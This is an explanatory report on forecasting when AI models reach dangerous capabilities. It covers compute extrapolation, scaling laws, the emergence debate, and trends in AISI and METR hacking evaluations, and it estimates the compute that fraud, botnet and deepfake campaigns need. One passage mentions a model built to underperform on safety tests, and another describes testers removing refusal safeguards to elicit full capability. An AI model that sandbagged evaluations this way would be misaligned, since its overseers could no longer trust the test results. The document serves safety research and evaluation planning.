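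If GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP is taken as the largest run, a requirement of 10^35 FLOP is 5 × 10^9 times as large, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 22.3. Suppose that each year runs grow fivefold and better algorithms cut the requirement to a third. The gap then shrinks by a factor of 15 a year. The natural logarithm of 15 is 2.71, so closing the gap takes 22.3 / 2.71 = 8.2 years. If runs grow threefold a year and the requirement falls to two-thirds, the yearly factor is 4.5 and closing the gap takes 14.8 years. Counting from GPT-4's release in 2023, runs would reach the requirement in 2031 in the first case and 2038 in the second.

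| Compute needed | Wait at 15 times a year | Wait at 4.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^28 FLOP | 2.3 years | 4.1 years |
| 10^32 FLOP | 5.7 years | 10.3 years |
| 10^35 FLOP | 8.2 years | 14.8 years |
| 10^41 FLOP | 13.3 years | 24.0 years |

Because of the logarithms, a hundredfold mistake in the requirement changes the date by only two or three years. But a mistake in the growth factor compounds every year, and such a mistake is the main reason Cotra's median date, 2052, now looks much too late. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her inputs implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, mostly because algorithms improved faster than she assumed. For a requirement of 10^35 FLOP, that difference alone shortens the wait from 17 years to 9. When John Crox put the measured rates into a 2023 update of Cotra's model, its estimate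 for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

The difference between eight and fifteen years matters for planning only if the defence is slow to build. If it takes ten years, a government that starts today finishes two years late in the fast case and about five years early in the slow one, so waiting to find out which case is real would be a mistake. If it takes three years, the government can measure the growth factor again each year and start building when the date is closer. In both cases, an upper bound on compute gives the latest date rather than the most likely one.

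The assumption of steady growth can instead make the formula's dates too early, because growth slows once developers reach the limit on what they can spend on a single training run. That spending can't outgrow the world economy. Epoch AI's forecasting model caps it at between 0.0137% and 1.46% of world output, which in 2023 meant between $16 billion and $1.7 trillion.

That model also corrects for the upper bound by multiplying the number of orders of magnitude above 10^25 FLOP by five-sevenths, a fraction chosen by judgement. A requirement of 10^35 FLOP becomes about 10^32. With this fraction, the model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median date of 2029, but its 90th percentile was 2084. Convergence Analysis tried other plausible values for the slowdown factor and the length, and some moved the median decades later.

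### What much smaller models can do

By 2026 there was enough evidence for a rough check. With the central inputs, the direct approach predicts that an expert judge would need about 850 tokens to recognize the output of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, an amount the largest training runs probably passed in 2025. Even if the best model of 2026 used ten times as much compute, and algorithms had become 30 times as efficient since 2023, its effective compute would still be less than a millionth of 10^35 FLOP.

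Models this far below the bound already do some things as well as leading experts, as o3 did on the virology test, but they are less reliable across a whole job. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest on its index of general capability.

These results are compatible with 10^35 as an upper bound, but they make it a poor estimate of the compute at which models become dangerous. An attacker doesn't need a model that can pass as a scientist for 16,000 words. A few good answers at the step where the plan would otherwise fail may be enough, and the attacker can check them and supply whatever is missing.

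### Comparison with specialised biology models

If a dangerous use depends on one narrow ability, an analyst can estimate the compute it needs from an existing model that performs the nearest harmless task. The analyst works out how much compute that model took to train, then adjusts for differences in difficulty and data. If the developer hasn't published the training compute, a standard rule for language models estimates it at six operations per parameter for every token of training data.

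DeepMind's first AlphaFold, from 2018, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, which one A100 chip running at its full rated speed could do in less than four days. AlphaFold 2, which made the breakthrough in predicting protein structures, took roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Both figures are more than 13 orders of magnitude below the direct approach's bound.

AlphaFold 2 needed data as well as compute. It learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had spent decades determining. If no such collection exists for another task, a developer can't make up for the lack of data with a few more chips, so AlphaFold 2's compute would be a misleadingly low estimate for that task.

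President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 made a similar distinction between general and specialised models. Developers had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA and protein sequences. The order set both values as interim thresholds until the Commerce Department defined its own, without explaining how they were derived. The lower threshold at least fits the evidence that specialised models achieve a lot with little compute, and few biology models had reached it at the time. It was never much of a financial barrier, since 10^23 operations would cost about $70,000 at the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed for larger runs.

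Sara Hooker's general objection, that training compute is a poor stand-in for risk, is especially persuasive in biology, because a sequence model's abilities depend heavily on which sequences it was trained on. A small model trained on dangerous viruses could be a greater concern than a huge one trained on plant proteins, yet only the huge one would cross the threshold. The word "primarily" creates another gap, because a general language model trained on a great deal of virology does not count as a biological-sequence model. The 10^26 threshold applies to it instead, even though it may give a novice more useful advice than a sequence model would.

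One biology model already exceeded the threshold when the order came out, and others soon followed. xTrimoPGLM, a protein model that Chinese researchers described in July 2023, has 100 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, which comes to 6 × 10^23 operations. EvolutionaryScale reported about 10^24 operations for its protein model ESM3 in 2024. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute and its partners released in February 2025, has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, using about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. By then President Trump had revoked the order. Evo 2's developers chose to exclude viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data, which a compute threshold would not have required them to do.

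### Adding up the tasks in past attacks

In *Small models, big threats* (2026), Prateek Puri, a researcher at the think tank RAND, takes four cases of harm that has already happened and works out how much compute an AI would need to cause the same harm. Puri breaks each case into the texts, images and sound recordings that a model would have to process or generate.

| Past case | What happened | What the simulated AI has to do |
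|---|---|---|
| Fraud against Ubiquiti, 2015 | Criminals posing as employees obtained over $46 million in transfers | Write 2,500 to 25,000 emails in 15 to 30 days |
| Brexit botnet | 13,000 automated accounts posted about 65,000 tweets in two weeks | Write 50,000 to 100,000 posts in 15 to 30 days |
| DeepNude, 2019 | An app made fake nude images from photographs of real people | Make 75,000 to 150,000 images in 50 to 100 days |
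| Voice-cloning fraud, 2023 | Callers imitated a victim's relative to ask for money | Understand and answer a spoken sentence in 1 to 2 seconds |

Puri ran popular open models on a V100, an older NVIDIA data-centre chip, and used profiling software to count the operations and memory transfers behind each kind of output. The speed an attacker needs is then

required speed = operations for all the outputs / time available

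and the same division gives the required memory bandwidth, which is how fast the chip must move data in and out of memory. Nobody knows exactly how long each post would be or how large a model the attacker would use. Puri therefore ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each unknown from a plausible range, calculates the result, and repeats this many times to find the spread. To be cautious, he also raised the top of each spread tenfold, to allow for extra work such as researching victims online, and lowered the bottom tenfold, to allow for more efficient software.

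A rough calculation shows why the botnet needs so little compute. In the largest case, a model with 30 billion parameters writes 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the whole campaign takes 6 × 10^17 operations, not counting the prompts. Over 15 days, that is about 5 × 10^11 operations a second, or 3% of the V100's rated speed.

A single V100 or an Apple M2 Ultra, a chip in high-end desktop computers, could supply the compute for most of each campaign's simulated range. Puri estimates ten V100s would exceed the top of every range. Such a system cost a few thousand dollars on eBay, and US export controls covered neither chip.

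Memory is also a limit. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format, more than a V100 can hold, so an attacker would have to compress the model or split it across chips. Live conversation is more demanding than the botnet. The chip has to read the whole model from memory for every token, so producing a 30-token reply in one second needs a bandwidth of about 1,800 gigabytes a second, twice the V100's. Neither problem is serious for an attacker with ten chips.

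### The overlap with ordinary business

A government might respond by lowering its compute thresholds until they cover such campaigns. To see what else the lower thresholds would cover, Puri estimated how much compute five ordinary uses of AI need, in teraFLOP (10^12 operations).

| Ordinary workload | TeraFLOP |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day of calls at a 20-seat call centre | 10^1–10^2 |
| Screening a day's email for fraud at a firm of 1,000 people | 10^2–10^3 |
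| Recognising objects during four hours of autonomous driving | 10^4–10^5 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins with AlphaFold | 10^5–10^6 |
| Training a recommendation system for advertising | 10^6–10^7 |

Puri's conclusion that each of these takes more compute than any of the campaigns is too strong. Even the smallest botnet in the simulation takes about 10^4 teraFLOP, a hundred times the upper figure for the call centre. That botnet makes 50,000 posts of 50 tokens each, using a model with 2 billion parameters. Puri also miscounts the tokens for the email figure, using 800,000 when a thousand employees with 100 emails of 100 tokens each makes 10 million.

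The policy conclusion holds without those two rows. Predicting a few hundred protein structures takes about as much compute as the larger botnets, and training the recommendation system takes more. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore also stop routine research and advertising. Puri suggests testing models directly for harmful abilities instead, but concedes that a dishonest developer could build a model to do badly on the tests.

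### Whether small models are good enough

The calculation assumes that a model with fewer than 30 billion parameters can do the work. Puri admits that this is not fully proven, and the evidence he cites is uneven, though it is good for single outputs. In one experiment, language models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more persuasive on political questions than a human control group. In other experiments, people recognised fake faces and synthetic voices only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Some of the voice models had fewer than 10 million parameters.

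The argument is less direct for fraudulent emails. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 wrote emails that worked as well as those of human experts, and several open models of about 30 billion parameters have since overtaken it on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the answer they prefer. But a model whose answers users prefer won't necessarily write emails that persuade an accounts department to make a payment, and none of these studies tested a small model on a whole campaign.

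The assumption becomes more plausible over time. Puri analysed more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to average 35% on six standard tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. He acknowledges that some of the drop may come from developers tuning their models to the tests. The direct approach also supports the assumption. Under its central inputs, 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than GPT-4 used, is enough to train a model that can write a convincing text of 500 tokens.

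An attack can still be difficult when the compute is cheap. The simulated fraudster already controls the company email accounts, and the botnet already has its 13,000 profiles. The criminals who defrauded Ubiquiti in 2015 did so without a language model, so the study measures the cost of automating their writing, not how much more they would have stolen. To estimate the added harm, an analyst would need to know how often such groups give up because they lack people to write the messages.

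Compute can still limit attacks whose harm grows with their size, and Puri gives drone swarms and mass surveillance as examples. Voice fraud is another. At the high end of his range, each live call needs about 1.8 × 10^12 operations a second for the language model alone. A hundred thousand simultaneous calls would need more than 10,000 V100s running at their full rated speed. Generating the same number of written posts over two weeks would need only a small fraction of one V100's capacity.

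## Predicting large models from small ones

The direct approach extrapolates so far beyond existing models that nobody will be able to check its result for years. AI developers make shorter extrapolations that they can check within months. They train a series of small models with the same method, fit a curve to the results, and use it to predict how a much larger model will perform.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

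The best-known case is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI predicted the model's final error at guessing the next token in a set of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. It did this by fitting a scaling law with an irreducible error term to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction was very accurate. By Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, each of those smaller models used at most about 2 × 10^21 FLOP.

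Low error on code does not tell anyone which programs a model can write. OpenAI therefore also predicted results on HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python functions, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. For each problem it estimated the pass rate, which is the share of attempts that work, and it found that

−(average log of the pass rate) ≈ α / C^k

where C is training compute and α and k are positive constants. As a made-up example, if ten times the compute halves the left-hand side, a typical pass rate of 1% rises to 10%, then to 32%, then to 56%. A developer can see the first of those improvements in models that still fail nine times out of ten.

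OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before training finished. It published the result for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It reported that its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except on the easiest group, where GPT-4 scored below the forecast.

The 15 hardest problems were not in any group, because the method needs a pass rate from every small model and nobody can estimate one for a problem that small models practically never solve. This is the most important gap for anyone who wants warning of a dangerous capability, since models practically never show the capability before it arrives. Performance on another task, Hindsight Neglect, was hard to predict for a different reason. In this task, a model must judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of whether it paid off.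 Earlier models had done worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so a curve through the earlier models would have pointed in the wrong direction.

OpenAI kept the model's size, data and compute secret, so outsiders can't reproduce its predictions. But it wrote that it hoped that registering such predictions before large training runs would become a common goal in the field.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

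A year earlier, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) had collected dozens of tasks where extrapolating from small models would not have predicted how well large ones perform. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph, the score stays near chance while compute grows by orders of magnitude, then climbs well above chance.

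| Ability | Model | Training compute when it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers after training to write out the working | LaMDA | 9 × 10^19 FLOP |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Beating chance on MMLU's exam questions | GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |

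The word-meaning task shows how easily people misread flat performance across model sizes. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, trained with roughly ten times as much compute, later succeeded without the change they had proposed.

The addition results show that the compute an ability needs can vary. After learning to write out intermediate steps, LaMDA could add 8-digit numbers with about 1/3,500 of the compute at which GPT-3 could add shorter numbers without writing out steps. This ratio is rough because the two models differ in other ways, but Wei and colleagues also warn that better data or training can change the point at which an ability appears.

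### Whether the jumps come from the scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the way researchers keep score. Suppose a model's chance p of getting each token right rises smoothly with size. If an answer has n tokens and earns credit only when all of them are right, then

score ≈ p^n

and the score stays near zero for a long time before it shoots up. If researchers count the wrong tokens instead, they expect n(1 − p) of them, a number that falls steadily as p rises.

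"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" scored the same arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family in two ways, all-or-nothing and with partial credit. The jump in performance disappeared under partial credit. When the researchers added test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance, because their successes had been too rare to show up in a short test. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the claimed cases of emergence. The researchers also produced "emergent" abilities in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

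Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this when they found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, error was already falling in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they pointed out that nobody could use this to predict when the scores would rise.

### A task with thirty steps

The same formula applies to an attack in which every step has to succeed. If an attack has 30 independent steps, all equally likely to succeed, the probability of completing it is the probability of completing one step, raised to the 30th power.

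| Success at each step | Success at all 30 | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | about 800 |
| 90% | 4% | 24 |
| 95% | 21% | 5 |
| 99% | 74% | 1.4 |

Raising the success rate on each step from 80% to 95% makes the whole attack about 170 times as likely to succeed. A tester who tried the full attack 100 times with the 80% model would have an 88% chance of seeing no successes. One or two generations later, the same tester might find that the attack works one time in five.

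Gradual improvement in a model can therefore still create a sudden danger. Even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about every benchmark, that should give a power company little reassurance, because a blackout also depends on an all-or-nothing result. Their argument is more useful to testers, but only if they know the steps a task involves. They can then measure success at each step, watch it rise from 80% to 90%, and calculate how the success rate for the whole task will change.

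The steps of a real attack are not independent, and Schaeffer and colleagues concede that tokens aren't either. If failures cluster in the same attempts, the success rate for the whole attack is higher than the one in the table. Retries help an attacker even more. If a model notices a failed step and can retry it once, its success rate rises from 80% to 96% at each step, and from 0.1% to 29% across all 30. A small change to the software around a model could therefore raise the success rate as much as a new generation of models would, though an attacker gets no second try if the failed step sets off an alarm.

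### Jumps that remain

Changing the scoring does not remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a test on MMLU and C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, with two continuous measures, one of which Schaeffer's team had also used. Models began to improve on both measures only after their error in pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text, had fallen below a certain level. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues also found a jump on MMLU when they measured the probability of the right answer.

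Chance also affects a model's performance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models to add numbers, changing only the random seed, and the results fell into two clusters even on a continuous measure. A developer that can afford only one large run might land in either cluster. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports a case in which several continuous measures, such as vocabulary use, jumped at the same time.

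In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of emergence as contested. For forecasting, whether a jump is "real" matters less than whether something measurable in small models changes before it. Schaeffer's team found such a measure for arithmetic, where wrong digits can be counted, but an equivalent for planning an intrusion is harder to identify.

### Forecasting an ability before it appears

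Snell's team looked for an early signal by giving weak models extra training. Their method starts with models that score no better than chance on a task when they see only a few examples in the prompt. The researchers fine-tune these models on the task and find that the fine-tuned versions start to beat chance at a higher pre-training error, which means at a smaller scale. More fine-tuning data moves that point further towards weak models. The researchers fit

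score = A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's pre-training error, D is the amount of fine-tuning data, B is roughly the score from guessing, and A sets how fast the score rises. E(D) is the error at which the ability appears, and they model it as

E(D) = k × (log D)^a + c

with k, a and c estimated from the data. They then reduce D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives a forecast of when a model will have the ability without fine-tuning.

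To test this, they fitted the formula to partly trained 3-billion-parameter versions of OpenLLaMA, an open language model, and checked the forecasts against versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. All four forecasts were close. When the researchers left the strongest of the small versions out of the fit, the method could forecast up to 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute of the best model used for the fit, depending on the task.

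Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of the true point. A nat is a unit of error, and an improvement of 0.1 nats means that a model gives the right token about 10% more probability on average. Another of their experiments shows that this margin is generous. Meta's LLaMA 2 solved almost none of the problems in APPS, a hard programming test, even with 70 billion parameters. They forecast that LLaMA 2 would begin to solve them after a further improvement of 0.15 nats, which they converted to about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. By that conversion, a forecast could be wrong by a factor of nearly three in model size and still count as a success, although many of the errors in the main experiment were much smaller. Nobody has checked the APPS forecast, since Meta released no larger LLaMA 2.

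*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) uses correlations across many families of existing models to improve predictions. This saves the cost of training a new series of small models, but the forecaster has to work with models that other people trained in different ways.

### How many months a fourfold reach gives

The earlier formula for converting a compute requirement into a date also converts reach into time. If the compute used in the largest runs grows fivefold a year, a fourfold reach corresponds to about ten months of growth (12 × ln 4 / ln 5).

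| Task | Reach in compute | Months at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times | 11 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times | 10 |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times | 6 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times | 5 |

If better algorithms also cut the compute needed to a third each year, as in the fast case of the earlier calculation, predicting what a model with four times the compute can do gives only six months' warning. The experiment takes up some of that time.

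The forecast in the opening example also gave a ten-month lead, and the defence was ready in time. With a five-month lead, the defence would have been a month late. Forecasting across a thousandfold increase in compute, as OpenAI did, would give a lead of more than four years, but OpenAI's method works only for problems that small models already solve occasionally.

These figures also depend on the forecaster having access to a model near the frontier. With a fourfold reach, a university group whose best model is 100 times smaller than the largest one would be forecasting abilities that the leading companies' models already had.

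### How often the curves fail

Snell's team chose tasks on which they already knew that larger models succeed. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) pooled existing data on many tasks and checked how often a simple law relates pre-training error to the task score. After a suitable transformation, the data closely fit a straight line in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. A more complicated curve might predict some of the other 61%, but a forecaster has to choose the curve before seeing the large model, when several shapes may fit the small models' results equally well.

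*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review, lists tasks on which scores jump, fall, or fall and then recover as models grow, and concludes that well-chosen measures remove only some of the irregularity. Averages are easier to predict. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) predicts the average error over many tasks but leaves individual tasks to future work. Such a prediction is useful to a company that wants to know whether its next model will be better overall, but much less useful to a defender worried about one ability, since that ability can jump while the average score rises steadily.

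Encouragingly, the same review reports that pre-training error corresponds closely to capability even when the model's size and design change, as long as the training data stay the same. If a developer adds a collection of virology papers only to the large run, a small model is therefore a poor guide to the large one's knowledge of virology.

Small models can also be misleading about new training methods. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, trained small language models with and without several well-known improvements. Some helped at both sizes tested, together reducing the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5. Others made the smaller models worse and only caught up with the standard method as size increased. Two small sizes are weak evidence for a trend, but the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is a larger example. Earlier work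 cited in the paper found it less efficient than an older design at small scales, while Sanderson and colleagues estimate that it reduces the compute needed at larger scales by a factor of 20 to 50. A developer that judged the transformer only by small runs would have forecast too little progress or abandoned the design.

### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

All of these curves are based on pre-training. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice exams, the model did equally well on average before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training that rewards answers people prefer, so a forecast based on pre-training alone missed little on those exams. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to make models reason through long problems. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, links these reasoning models' handling of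 multi-step tasks to large-scale reinforcement learning and to search while answering.

This weakens the older laws because a model can get better at solving problems without getting better at predicting text. Pre-training rewards it for predicting text, while reinforcement learning can reward it for solving problems. Two models with the same pre-training error may therefore have quite different abilities, and a law whose only input is pre-training compute can't account for the difference.

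Reinforcement learning may also create thresholds, because it can only reward successes that occur. On the 30-step task discussed earlier, a model that succeeds at 80% of steps completes the task about once in 800 attempts, often enough for a developer to reward it and build on it. A model that succeeds at 60% of steps completes it about once in 4.5 million attempts, which leaves almost no successes to reward. Two pre-trained models that both look hopeless at the task could therefore perform very differently after reinforcement learning. Developers can soften the threshold by rewarding individual steps, so its sharpness depends on choices that a forecaster outside the company won't see.

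A developer could run both stages on small models and fit a curve to the final results. But the developer would then also have to guess how the effect of reinforcement learning changes with model size. *Small-Scale Experiments* attributes much of the irregularity in task scores to difficulties that compound over several training stages.

### Watching a model while it trains

Another approach is to look for warning signs inside the large model as it trains. In the single-author preprint *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) did this for induction, the ability to notice that a token appeared earlier in a text and repeat what followed it. Induction depends on a simpler component that forms first and attends to the previous token.

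Howe trained 45 very small models on an artificial language. Thirty of them could learn induction and 15 could not, either because their training text never repeated itself or because they had only one layer. In the 30 capable models, the simpler component gave an alarm a median of 975 training steps before induction appeared, or about 15% of the training time up to that point. A rule based on the overall training error gave only 50 steps of warning. None of the 15 incapable models set off a false alarm. Howe then fixed the alarm rule in advance and applied it to new models of a different width and to others trained on a different language. The predicted intervals contained the true time in 19 of 20 cases.

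The rule failed when Howe built a language in which the simpler component was useful on its own. All ten models that could not learn induction then set off false alarms. The false alarms disappeared when the rule also required an early change in behaviour. No one can rely on precursor capabilities as warnings until their false alarms, as well as their lead times, have been measured.

Howe writes that the method is not established for frontier models. Researchers don't know the internal precursors of most dangerous capabilities, and a company that trains one frontier model has no deliberately incapable copies on which to test the method for false alarms. Even if the method did carry over, 15% of a hypothetical 100-day run would give about two weeks of warning. A developer could pause the run or tighten security in that time, but nobody could develop an antiviral drug.

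### Rare behaviour after release

Once a model is finished, its developer must also extrapolate from the thousands of questions in a safety test to the billions that users will ask. If a harmful question gets a useful answer once in 100,000 attempts, a test with 1,000 attempts has a 1% chance of revealing the problem, while a million attempts by users would almost certainly reveal it.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test question is to draw out the harmful answer, even when the model refuses every time in practice. They then look only at the most successful questions, and find that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. For example, if the best of 100 questions works once in 10^6 attempts and the best of 1,000 works once in 10^4,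 the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third, the best of 10,000 questions will work about once in 460 attempts and the best of 100,000 about once in 60.

The researchers tested the method on questions about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the combinations of test size and deployment size they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence.

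This method does not depend on how the developer trained the model, so reinforcement learning doesn't undermine it, but it can't be used to predict the next model. Jones and colleagues tested it over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of questions. They mostly measured the probability of a particular sentence or keyword, which is easier to compute than whether an answer would help someone. They also assumed that users ask the same kinds of questions as the testers. Attackers change their questions when the first ones fail, so the risk from a determined group could be well above the forecast.

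## Tests of existing models and their trends

Developers can test a trained model directly instead of predicting its abilities from smaller models. They can give it tasks that resemble the steps of an attack and count how many it completes. The results are a useful warning if developers act while scores are still well below the dangerous level, or if a series of results shows when later models will reach that level.

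### From a score to an alarm

Testers start with a threat model and choose tasks that represent its steps, such as finding a flaw in a web server. They then try to get the AI model to perform as well as it can, which is called elicitation. They give it software tools, clear instructions and several attempts, and often use a version without the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests. Finally, they score the results and compare them with a threshold.

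OpenAI ran four kinds of hacking test on its GPT-5.5 model, including one on a simulated network. The security company Irregular and the American and British governments' AI institutes ran their own tests. The British institute, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), has tested more than 30 frontier models since November 2023. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes methods ranging from automatically marked questions to experiments in which people attempt a task with and without a model.

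The threshold has to be below the dangerous level because the developer needs time to build safeguards, the next model may be far more capable, and testers may have missed part of what the current one can do. Developers call this margin a safety buffer.

### The buffers developers have used

The early safety frameworks tied testing to growth in effective compute. In 2023, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy called for new tests after every fourfold increase, and OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework called for them after every doubling. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in the fast case calculated earlier, a doubling takes about three months, a fourfold increase six months and a sixfold increase eight.

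Those figures describe growth from one model to the next. Within a single training run on a fixed set of chips, compute rises in proportion to time, so a 100-day run reaches a quarter of its final compute on day 25. If the developer tests the model that day and not again until the end of the run, the model might gain a dangerous ability in the 75 days between tests.

Developers have also set alert levels below the critical one. Later versions of Google DeepMind's framework use an alert threshold, a test result suggesting that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels, High and Critical. It requires adequate safeguards before release for models at the High level, and during development as well for models at the Critical level. The High level can serve as an early warning of the Critical one, but the interval between them may be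 too short to be useful.

Even a numerical threshold can be hard to apply. Anthropic's policy has one for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, which it defines as two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year. In November 2026, METR published an investigation of how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's work. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, read the report and the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. But part of METR's interval is below a doubling, and METR compared recent progress with a later period than the policy does. A company could therefore dispute the measurement, which would use up time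 the threshold was supposed to provide.

### AISI's hacking tests

AISI's results on hacking tasks can be used to check how well a trend works as a warning. Its narrow suite has 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In each, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system, for example by working out how a program functions without its source code.

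To put models on a common scale, AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert and calculates a time horizon with a method developed by METR. In its simplest form, the method fits the curve

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, H is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 80%, which is H / 4^(1/β). If β is 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

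AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time. With that limit, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

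### How late the trend would have been

The table gives a rough estimate of what this would have meant for a defender, extending both trends from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025 and Mythos Preview seven months later, in April 2026. AISI has since put the frontier at roughly two hours with the same token limit.

| | 80% horizon in April 2026 | Date of a two-hour horizon |
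|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 8 months | 29 minutes | August 2027 |
| Doubling every 4.7 months | 45 minutes | November 2026 |
| Measured | about 2 hours | April 2026 |

A defender who used the first trend would have expected models to complete two-hour tasks 16 months later than they did, and one who used the second, seven months later. If the defence took a year to build and the defender timed it to be ready on the predicted date, either error would have left a long period without protection. The calculation assumes that Sonnet 4.5 was on the trend line, and the two-hour figure is uncertain, but small corrections would not close the gap.

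AISI had checked how much its estimated doubling time of 4.7 months depended on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Even a doubling time of 4.1 months would have predicted only 52 minutes for April 2026. The check showed that the trend line fitted past models well, but it couldn't show whether later models would follow it.

Other researchers found similar rates. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research estimated 5.7 months for hacking since 2024, using tests of ten security professionals for comparison. The agreement makes it less likely that AISI's choice of tasks produced the trend. It provides little evidence about whether the trend will last, because the studies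 use the same basic method on many of the same models.

AISI does not know whether the results of the two spring 2026 models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. It can't tell from its test suite, because only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth after AISI removed the token limit.

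### Why METR ran out of tasks

METR had the same problem with software tasks. In January 2026, it enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). A few months later the larger suite was no longer enough, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable.

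If a model fails about half of the eight-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is close to eight hours, whatever the exact shape of the curve relating success to task length. If it solves nearly all of them, its 50% horizon is longer than the available tasks, and the estimate depends on how the analyst extends the curve. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model. The correction lowered the estimated 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older models less.

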